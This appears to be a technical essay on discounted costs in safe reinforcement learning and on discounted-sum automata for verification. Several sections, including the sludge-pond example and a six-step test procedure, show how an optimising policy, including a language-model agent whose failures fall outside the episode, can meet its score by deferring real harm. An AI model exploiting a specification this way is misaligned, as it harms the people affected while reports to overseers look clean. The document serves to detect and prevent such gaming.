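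Many requirements need both ordinary and discounted operators. For example, "Always, if there is a spill, then eventually a clean-up" can have an ordinary "always" and a discounted "eventually". The slowest clean-up determines the formula's value. With λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9, the plant must clean up every spill within ten hours, whether the spill happens in hour 5 or hour 50,000, because the discount depends on the delay since the spill. Writing this formula requires a logic that keeps the ordinary operators. Alur and colleagues discount every temporal operator. If the outer "always" also has a discount of 0.99, the formula's value is still 0.9009, above the threshold, when a spill happens in hour 230 and nobody ever cleans it up.

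Almagor and colleagues also consider discounted values that tend to a number other than 0, such as 1/2 for a designer who is ambivalent about the future. The weight of late harm still vanishes. If "eventually harm" tends to 1/2, "always no harm" has the value (1 − η(n))/2 when the first harm occurs at step n and 1/2 when there is no harm, so the difference is η(n)/2, which tends to 0 as n grows.

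A different extension does help. Almagor and colleagues show that model checking remains decidable if formulas can also multiply a value by a constant. A designer can then combine a discounted and an ordinary "eventually":

not (discounted "eventually release" or ½ × ordinary "eventually release").

If the first release comes at step n, the value is 1 − max(0.99ⁿ, ½). This is 0 for a release at step 0, 0.18 at step 20 and ½ at any step from 69 on. A run with no release has value 1. Any threshold above ½ therefore rejects every run with a release, however late, and the value is still lower for very early releases than for later ones.

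This formula rejects all three test runs, including the one that releases five tonnes at step 0. If the designer wants to accept that release, the formula could refer to "a release of more than five tonnes" in a step. But run 1 would then get the full value of 1, because it never releases more than one tonne at a time and the formula doesn't add up the releases. Limiting the total requires a specification that can sum releases across steps.

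## Testing whether an optimising policy will defer harm

A specification that permits late harm does no damage if causing that harm would not increase the policy's return. When a harm can be deferred, whether the policy defers it depends mainly on how fast the harm grows if left alone. The discount factor sets the growth rate below which deferral increases the discounted return.

### When deferral pays

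Suppose that sludge at the bottom of the plant's pond has to go into the river sooner or later. Flushing it out now does a harm of size 1, and each hour of waiting multiplies the harm by g because the sludge ferments. If the controller flushes after k hours, the real harm is gᵏ and the harm that enters the discounted sum is

gᵏ × λᵏ = (gλ)ᵏ.

Waiting lowers the counted harm whenever g < 1/λ. At λ = 0.99 the threshold is about 1.0101, so a harm is worth dealing with at once only if it doubles within about 69 steps. With the plant's hourly steps, that is just under three days, so by this measure a contamination that doubles every week is better left alone. If the designer shortens the step to a minute and keeps λ = 0.99, the harm has to double within about 69 minutes.

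| Growth per step (g) | Real harm after 500 steps | Counted harm at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1.005 | 12.1 | 0.08 |
| 1.0101 (1/λ) | 152 | 1 |
| 1.02 | about 20,000 | 131 |

With g = 0.995, the sludge breaks down by itself, so waiting is right with or without a discount. The discount is misleading when g is between 1 and 1/λ, because the actual harm then grows over time while its discounted value shrinks.

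The controller can end up deferring without a long-range plan. Every hour it makes the same comparison between flushing now and flushing an hour later, and if g is below 1/λ it waits every time. It flushes at the last permitted step if there is a deadline; otherwise it never flushes, and the harm in the pond grows without limit.

An uncertain deadline doesn't change the condition. Suppose the pond bursts with probability q at each step and releases whatever harm has built up. If the controller never flushes, the expected counted harm is

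qgλ/(1 − (1 − q)gλ),

which is below 1 exactly when gλ < 1, whatever the value of q. With q = 1% and g = 1.005, never flushing has an expected real harm of 1.99 and an expected counted harm of 0.66. The policy nearly doubles the expected harm and improves its score by a third.

A budget makes deferral possible even above the threshold. The condition g < 1/λ identifies the action that minimises counted harm, but a policy under a budget only has to stay within it. With g = 1.02 and B = 10, the controller can leave the sludge for 236 hours, by which time the real harm is 107 and the counted harm is 9.99. It will do so if flushing reduces its reward, for example because the plant must shut down for an hour. Comparing g with 1/λ is therefore a good test for a policy that minimises counted harm, but for a policy that only has to stay within a budget, the reviewer also needs to know how much of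 the budget is left.

### Failing late and never failing

Pole balancing, a standard textbook example in reinforcement learning, shows the same incentive to defer harm in a setting where it is useful. A cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 at every other step. A first fall at step K then contributes −λᴷ to the discounted return, so the agent does better the longer it keeps the pole up.

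The designer wants the agent to postpone the fall here, because nothing gets worse while the pole is standing. But, as with a discounted "always", a late fall scores almost the same as no fall. With λ = 0.99, an agent that delays the fall from step 100 to step 500 avoids 98% of the discounted loss, and has little left to gain from preventing the fall entirely.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, measure risk with a generalisation of this quantity that accounts for the size of violations and combines several constraints. If each step is either safe or unsafe and the policy is deterministic, the measure reduces to the expected value of λᴺ, where N is the step of the first violation. They prove that, for deterministic systems and policies, the measure is zero at a state exactly when the policy never violates a constraint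 from that state on.

The smooth approximation that Hao and colleagues use in training gives even safe states a value slightly above zero, so in practice they treat a small positive value as the boundary. At λ = 0.99, a boundary of 0.01 would classify a state as safe even if its first violation is 459 or more steps away. Hao and colleagues also design each training update to lower the measure, which a policy can do by delaying a violation as well as by preventing it. They report low violation rates on an emergency-braking task and four other control benchmarks, so this weakness need not appear in tasks where danger is near.

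### How large a failure penalty has to be

Designers often handle failure by subtracting a large penalty from the reward and hoping that it is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is sound. They call a state viable if some controller can keep the system out of failure for ever from there. Once the system leaves the viable states, it will eventually fail. They prove that if it always does so within T steps, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal controller that starts in a viable state avoids failure. Such a controller also earns as much reward as any safe controller can, and it remains optimal if the penalty is raised further.

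In discrete time their formula is

p* = [R(1 − λᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − λ) + (r₁ − r₂)/λ − v]/λᵀ.

R is the highest reward per step in states where failure is already certain, r₁ is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead to a viable state, r₂ is the lowest reward for any action that does, and v is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe control. The bracket bounds what the agent could gain by giving up safety, and dividing by λᵀ offsets the discounting of the penalty before it arrives.

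This last factor grows quickly. If the bracket is 1 and λ = 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps, 152 for 500 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The formula can overestimate the penalty a system needs, but it is exact in one of Massiani and colleagues' examples. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the ledge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. The discount divides the weight by e (about 2.72) in each unit of time. With the shelf length and speed used in their plots, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 295 if it takes five and about 44,000 if it takes ten.

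A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't always reduce the required penalty. If staying safe brings a negative reward at every step, as it does on the shelf, weaker discounting lowers the value of staying safe for a long time. In the robot example, the required penalty then starts to rise again.

The penalty needed to prevent failure depends on the reward as well as the delay. In a satellite simulation with a discount factor of 0.6, failure meant crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for being at the desired position with no radial motion, any penalty above zero was enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near that position at any speed raised the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect reward on a course that was bound to fail. Penalising high speed and thruster use instead raised it to 136.

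The formula doesn't include the date on which the system leaves the viable states. Waiting makes a budget fixed at step 0 easier to satisfy, but it doesn't weaken a penalty in the reward relative to the gain. If the agent considers a fatal shortcut at step 1,000, the gain and the penalty both carry the factor λ¹⁰⁰⁰, which cancels. The only timing that matters is the delay between the shortcut and the failure, so a penalty that deters the agent at step 0 also deters it at step 1,000.

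This protection depends on using the same discount factor for the reward and the penalty. Suppose the reward has a factor of 0.999 and the penalty 0.99, and the agent maximises the difference between the two sums measured from step 0. If failure follows the shortcut immediately, a penalty 1,000 times as large as the gain deters the agent only up to step 763, after which the discounted gain is larger. A reviewer who finds two discount factors in a penalised reward should repeat this calculation for the planned service life.

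Massiani and colleagues conclude that when failure is delayed and one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. If an overfull pond at the plant is certain to overflow within 500 hours, a penalty on the overflow has to be about 150 times as large as one that applies as soon as the pond passes the point of no return. That point is hard to find because engineers seldom know the exact set of viable states.

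The theorem covers only deterministic dynamics and exact solutions, and its proof fails when a neural network approximates the value function. It also applies only when the specification bans failure entirely. If the specification permits some discounted risk, there may be no fixed penalty for which every optimal policy complies and earns the most reward the specification allows. In a two-action example with λ = 0.1 and a permitted risk of 0.01, the best compliant policy takes the failing action 10% of the time. At a penalty of 10, all mixtures of the two actions score equally, including the one that always fails. At any higher penalty, the agent never takes the failing action, so it complies but gives up reward that the specification allows. At any lower penalty, it always takes the failing action and exceeds the permitted risk.

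*The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent and its human overseer, obtains a finite penalty for randomised policies by adding an assumption. With costs c₁ for asking the human and c₂ for overseeing the agent, the penalty has to exceed

(c₁ + c₂)/((1 − λ)η),

where η is a minimum that every unsafe policy's violations must reach. The proof requires each unsafe policy to lose at least η times the penalty. Where a policy can postpone its first violation indefinitely, no such minimum exists if later violations are discounted. Anyone relying on this bound should ask how late a violation can come in the world model, and not only how unlikely it can be.

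### Training with a discount, evaluating without one

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning commonly train with discounted costs and report undiscounted ones. An early example is *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020), which plots discounted reward against undiscounted constraint cost. Undiscounted cost is the right one to report because it counts a violation at step 900 as fully as one at step 9, but the policy has learned from the discounted cost instead.

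How much the difference matters depends on where the discount enters the algorithm. Many methods multiply the cost by a weight and raise the weight while measured costs exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this weight may respond to the actual costs of recent episodes, while the part of the algorithm that judges individual actions estimates the discounted cost from the current state onwards. A late violation then still raises the weight, and the algorithm still attributes the violation to the actions just before it, so the policy can't comply simply by delaying the violation. However, the algorithm attributes almost none of the violation to actions taken hundreds of steps earlier, which makes the method poorly suited to slow harms such as a filling pond.

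If the designer instead converts the whole limit into a discounted budget, as Ma and colleagues did, a policy can again meet the budget by delaying harm. Tetteh and Fleming use episodes of up to 1,000 steps and limit the total cost to 25, which converts to a discounted budget of 2.5 at λ = 0.99. A policy that is safe for 367 steps and then commits a violation at each of the remaining 633 would comply with that budget, but its total cost would be about 25 times the intended limit.

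Their own results concern a different weakness, the gap between average and worst episodes. They evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running each final policy for 100 episodes. The mean cost of the worst ten episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit across algorithms and tasks. The mean cost over all 100 episodes also exceeded the limit in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report. The exception had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in its worst ten episodes, and its return on the task was poor.

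These overruns aren't evidence of deferral, because the costs are totals for whole episodes and don't show when the violations happened. A result from one of the stricter methods Tetteh and Fleming tried is also evidence against discounting as the main cause. The method adapts Sauté RL by giving the policy the remaining share of the budget without discounting, so that share can only fall. On the navigation task with dense hazards, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes still stayed above about 130, and the policies lost most of their return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the agent has to go to do its task.

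In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) restart the discount at every state, much as Gan and Mandal propose. They require the expected discounted cost from each visited state onwards to be at most δ, and prove that if δ ≤ ελᵀ, the expected cost of any single step within the next T steps is at most ε. Their experiments use δ = 0.1 and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, which they say amounts to looking at least 100 steps ahead.

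With λ = 0.99, a certain violation up to 229 steps ahead breaks this limit, while one 230 steps ahead passes. The limit applies again at every later state, so a policy that satisfies it everywhere can't contain a certain violation at any date. However, a controller may detect a violation too late to prevent it. If the pond takes 400 hours to drain, 229 hours of warning are not enough, and no compliant action is left by the time the violation comes within range.

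That comparison covers six tasks, from robot control to driving, and scores each policy by the undiscounted share of steps that are unsafe. In a task with a speed limit, an agent trained without constraints broke the limit on 95% of steps. With the constrained methods, the rate ranged from 0.63% to 27%. Constraints with a discounted cost can therefore greatly reduce undiscounted violations when unsafe actions have immediate effects. The scores don't measure harms that build up slowly, because the violations in these tasks are events such as speeding and collisions.

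Other researchers avoid the mismatch by keeping the discount out of the safety requirement. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy the undiscounted amount of cost it may still incur, which starts at the limit and falls with every cost. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) discounts the reward but requires the system to be in a safe state at every step.

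### What experiments have not measured

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the discount factor of the cost and records when in the episode violations occur. *SaFormer* comes closest. It tests simulated robots under both discounted and undiscounted limits on cumulative torque. Its method did better than the alternatives in both settings, but this result concerns meeting a given limit and doesn't show whether stronger discounting pushes the cost towards the end of the run.

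There are also no documented cases of a deployed system deferring harm because of a discount factor. The concern rests on calculations about optimal policies, and a trained policy may be far from optimal. A schedule such as "safe for 230 steps, then harmful for ever" requires the policy to track the time or the allowance, and ordinary training may never find it. Deferral by neglect is more plausible, because the policy only has to prefer waiting one more step each time. The lack of reported cases is still weak evidence of safety, since a total cost per episode can't reveal a shift towards later harm.

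For agents built on language models, the end of the episode probably matters more than the discount factor. Language models are often trained with a discount factor of 1, which gives every step in an episode full weight. But the episode usually ends when the model finishes its response or task, and anything that happens afterwards has zero weight unless the final score accounts for it. If an agent writes software that passes its tests today and fails in a month, the failure is outside the episode and affects training no more than it would under an extremely steep discount. A reviewer therefore cannot rule out deferral just because the discount factor is 1.

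### A test for deferral

The following test needs a simulator or another world model that can run for longer than a training episode.

1. List everything in the world model that can hold harm for later, such as ponds, debts, wear, unrepaired faults and postponed maintenance. If there is nothing of this kind, the policy has little opportunity to defer.

2. Estimate how fast each of these harms grows per step and compare the rate with 1/λ. Mark every harm with g between 1 and 1/λ, and check the budget separately for those that grow faster.

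3. Train or compute policies with several discount factors for the cost, for example 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, and leave the reward's discount unchanged. Use a fixed number of steps so that the undiscounted total is finite. Convert the budget for each factor from the same intended rate of harm. Otherwise a change in strictness could look like a change in timing.

4. Record the cost of every step and plot the average by step number over many runs. If the costs move later as the factor falls, the discount is the likely cause. A late peak that appears at every factor, including 1, points to the task itself or to the end of the episode.

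5. Run each policy for at least twice the length of a training episode, and count any harm still in storage at the end at full weight. A controller that finishes with a full pond and a clean record has only moved the harm outside the measurement.

6. Include a version of the task in which deferral is easy and clearly profitable, such as the sludge example with g = 1.005. If the training method doesn't find the deferring policy even there, a clean result on the real task may only show that the optimiser is weak, and a stronger one could still exploit the specification.

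## Checking a system with discounted-sum automata

A simulator tests only the runs it produces. With discounted-sum automata, a reviewer can check every possible run of a finite model, including infinite ones. Some of these checks work at any rational discount factor λ. The hardest ones have exact algorithms only when λ is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These factors discount later harm very steeply.

### Three questions for a reviewer

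In a discounted-sum automaton, each event moves the machine from one state to the next, and each move has a numerical weight. For the waste plant, the states could be the levels of the pond, the events could be the hourly weather, and the weights could be the tonnes released into the river.

In a deterministic automaton, each event has at most one transition from each state, so a sequence of events has only one run. A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions from the same state for the same event. These transitions could represent an operator's choice to release waste or store it in the same weather. Boker and Henzinger define the value of a sequence as the lowest discounted sum among its runs. For the plant, this is the least discounted harm possible in that weather.

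Three questions about such automata are standard in formal verification:

| Question | Formal meaning | Meaning for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Does any sequence have a value within the threshold? | Is there any weather in which the plant could meet its budget? |
| Universality | Does every sequence have a value within the threshold? | Is there a way to meet the budget in every weather? |
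| Inclusion | Is one automaton's value never higher than another's? | Can a new plant do as little harm as the old one in every weather? |

Reversing the sign of every cost turns emptiness into the basic safety check of whether any run exceeds the budget. Linear programming finds the highest possible discounted sum from each state in polynomial time at any rational λ. A reviewer with a finite model can therefore determine exactly whether every run stays within the budget at λ = 0.99.

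Universality is harder to check, and it allows the operator hindsight, because the run that meets the budget can depend on weather that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the operator must decide tonight whether to lower the pond, but the right choice depends on tomorrow's rain. Universality can then hold even though no controller can guarantee the budget. To find out whether a controller can, a reviewer has to solve a two-player game in which the controller sees only the weather so far. This game is easier to solve than universality. Boker and Henzinger note that an algorithm can always find the best strategy in a discounted game, whereas it is still open whether universality for a given threshold is decidable.

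### A comparator with five states

A comparator automaton reads a sequence of costs and compares its discounted sum with another value. In the 2022 paper by Bansal and colleagues, that value is the discounted sum of a second sequence, read alongside the first. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021), it is a fixed threshold, as a budget requires.

Such a comparator can use the remaining allowance as its state. If λ = 1/2, each cost is 0 or 1, and the budget is 3/2, the allowance starts at 3/2. At each step the comparator subtracts the cost from the allowance and doubles the result. It rejects the run if the allowance becomes negative. It accepts the run permanently if the allowance is at least 1/(1 − λ) = 2, because every continuation then stays within the budget.

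| Allowance | After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 (start) | 3, so accept for ever | 1 |
| 1 | 2, so accept for ever | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2, so reject for ever |

With the two permanent verdicts, this makes five states. One harmless first step is enough for permanent acceptance, because even if every later step has a harm of 1, the discounted sum is 1, well within the budget.

The comparator rejects only runs that have a cost at step 0, at step 1 and at least once more. The first two costs use up the budget exactly, so a third harm at any later step, even step 1,000,000, pushes the total over it. A program that adds up the sum in double precision would miss a third harm at step 53 or later, because it would round the total back to 3/2. The comparator detects it because it works with small exact numbers.

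Bansal and colleagues store a slightly different number that carries the same information. They write the threshold in base 1/λ and record how far the costs so far exceed the threshold's digits. For example, 3/2 is 1.1 in base 2. The number of states is roughly proportional to the largest cost and to the number of digits before the expansion starts to repeat.

To check a controller, the algorithm runs the comparator alongside the model and determines whether the controller can always avoid the rejecting state. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. In about 290 test games with λ = 1/2 and random costs, the comparator method solved games with more than 50,000 states, while the usual method, which repeatedly updates the value of each state, solved only games with fewer than 200.

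Besides being faster, a comparator can be combined with an ordinary temporal requirement in a single model, as Bansal and colleagues show. A reviewer could ask for a controller that keeps the discounted sum within the budget and also never empties the pond into the river. Methods that look for the lowest possible sum generally can't add such a requirement, since the controller with the lowest sum may violate it while another with a slightly higher sum meets both the budget and the requirement.

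The usual method has the advantage of working at any rational λ. In a finite game without chance, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so optimal play ends in a repeating loop. Its discounted sum is a fraction whose denominator can't exceed a known limit. After enough rounds, the range of possible values contains only one such fraction, which is the exact value. For 1/λ between 1 and 2, Bansal and colleagues bound the number of rounds by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the number of states and the other to λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.99, λ/(1 − λ) is 99, so it is still possible to solve games exactly.

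### Why whole numbers make the difference

Suppose all costs are whole numbers, 1/λ is a whole number, and the budget is a fraction with denominator q. Subtracting a whole number and multiplying by a whole number can't produce a larger denominator, so every allowance is a multiple of 1/q. There are finitely many multiples of 1/q between zero and the threshold for permanent acceptance, so the comparator needs finitely many states. If the costs are fractions, multiplying all costs and the budget by a common denominator of the costs reduces the problem to this case.

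At other factors the denominators can grow without limit. Take λ = 2/3, a budget of 1 and costs of 0 or 1. The next allowance is 3/2 times what is left after the current cost. If the first cost is 0, and from then on the system incurs a cost of 1 whenever the allowance is at least 1, the allowances are

1, 3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32, …

The denominator doubles every time, so no allowance ever repeats, and none reaches the threshold of 3 for permanent acceptance. A finite comparator would eventually use the same state for two different allowances. But some continuation fits within the larger allowance and not the smaller one, so the comparator would misclassify one of the two runs.

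The same argument applies to the plant's budget of 10 at λ = 0.99, where the denominators are powers of 99. A few budgets are exceptions, such as zero, which needs only two states at any λ because any harm violates it.

In the 2022 paper, Bansal and colleagues prove that the comparator for two sequences is finite exactly when 1/λ is a whole number. They construct a sequence whose sum is exactly 1, even though every finite beginning of it could still lead to a total above or below 1. If a finite automaton reached the same state after two such beginnings, 1/λ would have to solve an equation with whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of −1, which is impossible for a fraction that isn't a whole number.

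They then use the comparator to decide inclusion. In this paper the value of a sequence is the highest sum of any run, so inclusion can mean that a new controller's worst case is never worse than the old one's on the same events. The algorithm forms all pairs of runs, one from each controller, that read the same events. It uses the comparator to keep the pairs in which the new controller's sum is no larger, and checks whether every run of the new controller appears in one of these pairs. If some runs are missing, the algorithm can produce a finite automaton that describes every sequence of events on which the new controller is worse, from which a reviewer can learn much more than from a bare "no".

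This places inclusion in PSPACE, whereas the best earlier algorithm took exponential time. The result assumes that numbers in the input are written in unary, so 1,000 is a thousand strokes. If they are written in ordinary digits, the comparator can be exponentially larger than the input.

### Making an automaton deterministic

Deterministic automata have polynomial-time algorithms for all three questions, which is a reason to try converting nondeterministic automata into deterministic ones. Boker and Henzinger prove that this conversion is always possible in the whole-number case if the automaton has a transition for every event in every state.

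Their construction tracks every state the original automaton could have reached. For each state, it stores the gap described earlier, the extra cost of reaching that state compared with the lowest-cost route, rescaled at every step. If costs are whole numbers, only finitely many gap values remain after the construction discards routes whose cost is too high.

If the original automaton has n states and its whole-number transition weights differ by at most m, the deterministic one can still have up to mⁿ states. With ten states and weights from 0 to 5, the limit is about 9.8 million. Boker and Henzinger also give examples in which exponential growth is unavoidable.

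For every other rational factor, some automaton has no deterministic equivalent. With λ = 2/5, their example has a free route, which costs 0 at every step, and a second route whose cost at each step is the number in the event. Negative numbers are savings. If the events are 2, −4, −2, 0, −2 and so on, the extra cost of the second route, rescaled after each event, is

5, 5/2, 5/4, 25/8, 45/16, …

These values never repeat, and a deterministic automaton would have to distinguish them all, because a long enough series of reductions in weight would give the second route the lower total. It would therefore need infinitely many states. Other automata can still have a deterministic equivalent at such discount factors. The construction gives a correct result whenever it stops, so a reviewer can try it at λ = 0.99, but it may not finish.

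The requirement of a transition for every event also matters, because without it a route can get stuck, and Boker and Henzinger show that no discount factor then guarantees an equivalent deterministic automaton. The construction can never discard a route, however high its total, because all the others may get stuck. A missing transition acts like an infinite weight, which discounting cannot make small.

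### Approximating by cutting runs short

An approximate deterministic automaton always exists, at every discount factor. The simplest way to build one is to follow the original automaton exactly for a fixed number of steps, L, and then charge the same amount for every later step, whatever happens. If this amount is midway between the lowest and highest cost and the two differ by m, the error is at most

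mλᴸ/(2(1 − λ)).

Suppose the plant releases between zero and one tonne an hour and λ = 0.99. Cutting the runs after 619 steps and counting half a tonne for every later hour keeps the error below 0.1. Now suppose two plants are both clean for 619 hours, after which one stays clean forever and the other releases a tonne every hour forever. Their exact discounted sums are 0 and 0.199, but the approximation gives both a value of 0.099, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Discounting keeps the error small by giving little weight to late emissions, which also hides distant harm.

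This method is impractical because the automaton needs a state for every possible sequence of 619 events, which is about 10¹⁸⁶ states with only two kinds of weather. Boker and Henzinger therefore propose rounding the extra costs in the exact construction to a fixed resolution. The discount shrinks later rounding errors, so their total stays within the required precision even over an infinite run. With λ = 128/129 (about 0.992), costs that differ by at most 1 and a precision of 1/128, this turns an automaton with n states into one with at most about two million to the power n states. They also prove that the size must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and that it must grow as λ approaches 1.

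*Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022) constructs finite approximate comparators for discount factors λ where 1/λ is 1 plus a power of 1/2, so λ can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. With λ = 128/129, costs between −1 and 1, a threshold of 0 and a precision of 1/128, the comparator has about 4.2 million states, which a computer can handle. It approximates the discounted sum from below, so a reviewer who uses it to enforce a limit should leave a margin for the error.

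A reviewer also needs a margin when comparing automata approximately. With precision ε, a "no" from Boker and Henzinger's procedure is certain, but a "yes" means only that the first value never exceeds the second by more than ε. The reviewer can allow for this error by testing against a budget of B − ε. A "yes" then proves that the value never exceeds B, but the procedure may answer "no" for a system that narrowly meets the real budget.

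### More than one discount factor

Two systems being compared may use different discount factors, for example because an operator and a regulator chose them separately. Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, prove that inclusion is decidable for two nondeterministic automata if each has a single discount factor from the whole-number case, even if the two factors differ.

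Their algorithm relies on one set of weights shrinking faster than the other. After enough steps, a single bad choice in the automaton with the larger λ loses more value than the other automaton could make up. The algorithm examines all combinations of runs up to this point. From there, it finds the best continuations for the automaton with the larger λ, then chooses the best of these for the other automaton.

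If the second automaton can still gain up to six times the smallest penalty for a bad choice in the first, the algorithm must fully examine five steps when the discount factors are 1/2 and 1/3, and 177 steps when they are 0.99 and 0.98. If the factors are very close together and are written in ordinary digits in the input, the algorithm can use exponential memory.

The discount factors don't have to be whole numbers if one of the automata is deterministic. For any two rational factors, Boker and Hefetz can decide whether the deterministic automaton's value is never higher than the nondeterministic one's, or whether the two values are always equal. Their method does not cover the opposite inequality because it relies on finding the deterministic automaton's highest value, which is easy only when each sequence has a single run.

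Several discount factors within one automaton make inclusion undecidable, even if all of them belong to the whole-number case. A modeller might want this if some steps last an hour and others a day. Boker and Hefetz prove undecidability with two-counter machines, the simple programs that Almagor and colleagues used for temporal logic with averages. Ordinary discounting makes it hard to imitate a counter, because a later subtraction counts for less than an earlier addition. But if a step with factor λᵢ always costs 1 − λᵢ, the discounted sum of n steps is

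1 − λ₁λ₂…λₙ,

which doesn't depend on the order of the steps. For factors of 1/4 and 1/5 the sum is 0.95 either way round.

The proof assigns the factor 1/5 to each addition and 1/4 to each subtraction in one automaton, and swaps the two factors in part of the other. The two products are equal exactly when there are as many additions as subtractions, so comparing the values tests whether the counter is back at zero. Other parts of the second automaton check the program's other steps. An algorithm for inclusion could therefore decide whether any such program halts with both counters at zero, which no algorithm can do.

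A modeller can avoid this by letting the discount factor depend only on the events so far, not on which run the automaton follows. Boker and Hefetz report that inclusion is then in PSPACE if all factors belong to the whole-number case and both automata use the same rule.

### Settled results

In the following table, "whole-number" refers to factors in the whole-number case. Universality is the special case of inclusion in which the second automaton gives every sequence the value B. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE. Pseudo-polynomial time is polynomial in the values of the numbers, not in their number of digits.

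| System | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automata, one rational factor | Emptiness, universality, inclusion | Polynomial time | Boker and Henzinger |
| Nondeterministic automaton, one rational factor | Emptiness | Polynomial time | Boker and Hefetz |
| Finite two-player game without chance | Can the controller guarantee the budget? | Pseudo-polynomial time; linear in the size of the game for whole-number factors | Bansal and colleagues (2021) |
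| Nondeterministic automata, same whole-number factor | Inclusion, equality | PSPACE-complete if numbers are in strokes | Bansal and colleagues (2022) |
| Deterministic and nondeterministic automaton, one rational factor each | Is the deterministic value never higher, or always equal? | PSPACE if factors are in strokes | Boker and Hefetz |
| Nondeterministic automata, different whole-number factors | Inclusion, equality | Decidable, but perhaps not in PSPACE | Boker and Hefetz |
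| Several whole-number factors in one automaton | Inclusion, equality | Undecidable | Boker and Hefetz |

The table has no entry for universality or inclusion when nondeterministic automata share a factor such as 0.99, because nobody has settled that case.

### Halving the weight once per block

In the whole-number case, the discount factor λ is at most 1/2, so a harm ten steps away has a weight of at most 1/1,024. Learning systems commonly use factors around 0.99, as in the robot benchmark of Ma and colleagues, which would give the same harm a weight of 0.904. Replacing 0.99 with 1/2 would make the algorithms work, but if each step were an hour, a release tomorrow would have almost no weight.

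A designer could instead keep the weight constant for a block of steps and then halve it. This is an illustration, not a published method. At λ = 0.99 the ordinary discounted weight halves about every 69 steps, so steps 0 to 68 would have weight 1, steps 69 to 137 weight 1/2, the next 69 steps weight 1/4, and so on.

These weights are never less than 0.99ᵗ. Since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.4998, just under 1/2, 0.99ᵗ is no larger than the block's weight at the start of each block, and it only falls from there. So if the block-weighted sum of costs is within the budget, the discounted sum at λ = 0.99 is too. The block length has to be rounded up for this to work. With blocks of 68 steps, step 68 would have a weight of 0.5, which is less than 0.99⁶⁸, about 0.505. For any λ, the right length is ln 2/ln(1/λ), rounded up, which is 693 steps at λ = 0.999.

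If each block counts as one long step, the only discount factor is 1/2. A comparator subtracts the costs during a block and doubles the remaining allowance at the end. If the plant releases either zero or one tonne each hour and its budget is 10, every allowance is a whole number. The largest possible sum from the start of a block is 69 + 69/2 + 69/4 + …, or 138, so the comparator can accept permanently if the allowance reaches 138 at the start of a block. It stores the allowance and the position in the block, which takes fewer than 7,200 states. Bansal and colleagues' inclusion algorithm works for any way of adding up costs that has a finite comparator, so a similar comparator for two sequences would make inclusion decidable for the block weights.

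The disadvantage is that block weighting makes the limit stricter. A constant release of c tonnes an hour has a block-weighted sum of 138c, compared with 100c at λ = 0.99, so a budget of 10 permits only 0.072 tonnes an hour indefinitely, instead of 0.1. Raising the budget to 13.8 would restore the limit of 0.1, but the check would then guarantee only that the discounted sum at 0.99 is at most 13.8.

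The block weights also don't prevent postponed harm. The plant now has to be clean for 265 hours, instead of 230, before it can release a tonne every hour forever. A single release of 1,000 tonnes at step 1,000 has a block-weighted sum of 0.061, so it still passes easily.

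## The questions no algorithm is known to settle

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide universality or inclusion for nondeterministic discounted-sum automata on infinite sequences when the discount factor λ is a rational number, such as 0.99, for which 1/λ isn't a whole number. Boker and Hefetz proved that no such algorithm exists for automata that mix several discount factors.

Boker (2024) still lists both questions as open in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Real-Valued Discount Factors*, ten years after Boker and Henzinger did. *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (2023) attributes the lack of progress to difficulties in number theory. Most of these difficulties appear in a short puzzle about adding fractions.

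### The target discounted-sum problem

Given a rational discount factor λ, rational weights a and b, and a rational target t, the target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2015) credit the problem to Jean-François Raskin, who came across it while analysing discounted-sum automata. They published a corrected version of the paper in November 2025.

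Two different weights a and b can always be converted to 0 and 1. Subtracting a from every weight lowers the sum of an infinite sequence by a/(1 − λ), and dividing by b − a then leaves only the weights 0 and 1. The target changes in the same way. For example, with λ = 1/2, weights 2 and 5, and a target of 7, the new target is (7 − 4)/3 = 1. For a plant that releases either nothing or one tonne each hour, the problem is to decide whether the discounted total of some run exactly equals the budget.

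We can track the remaining allowance here too. Suppose λ = 2/5. Each new allowance is then 5/2 times what is left after subtracting the current cost, and later steps can contribute at most 1/(1 − λ) = 5/3. A sequence hits the target if and only if its allowance always stays between 0 and 5/3.

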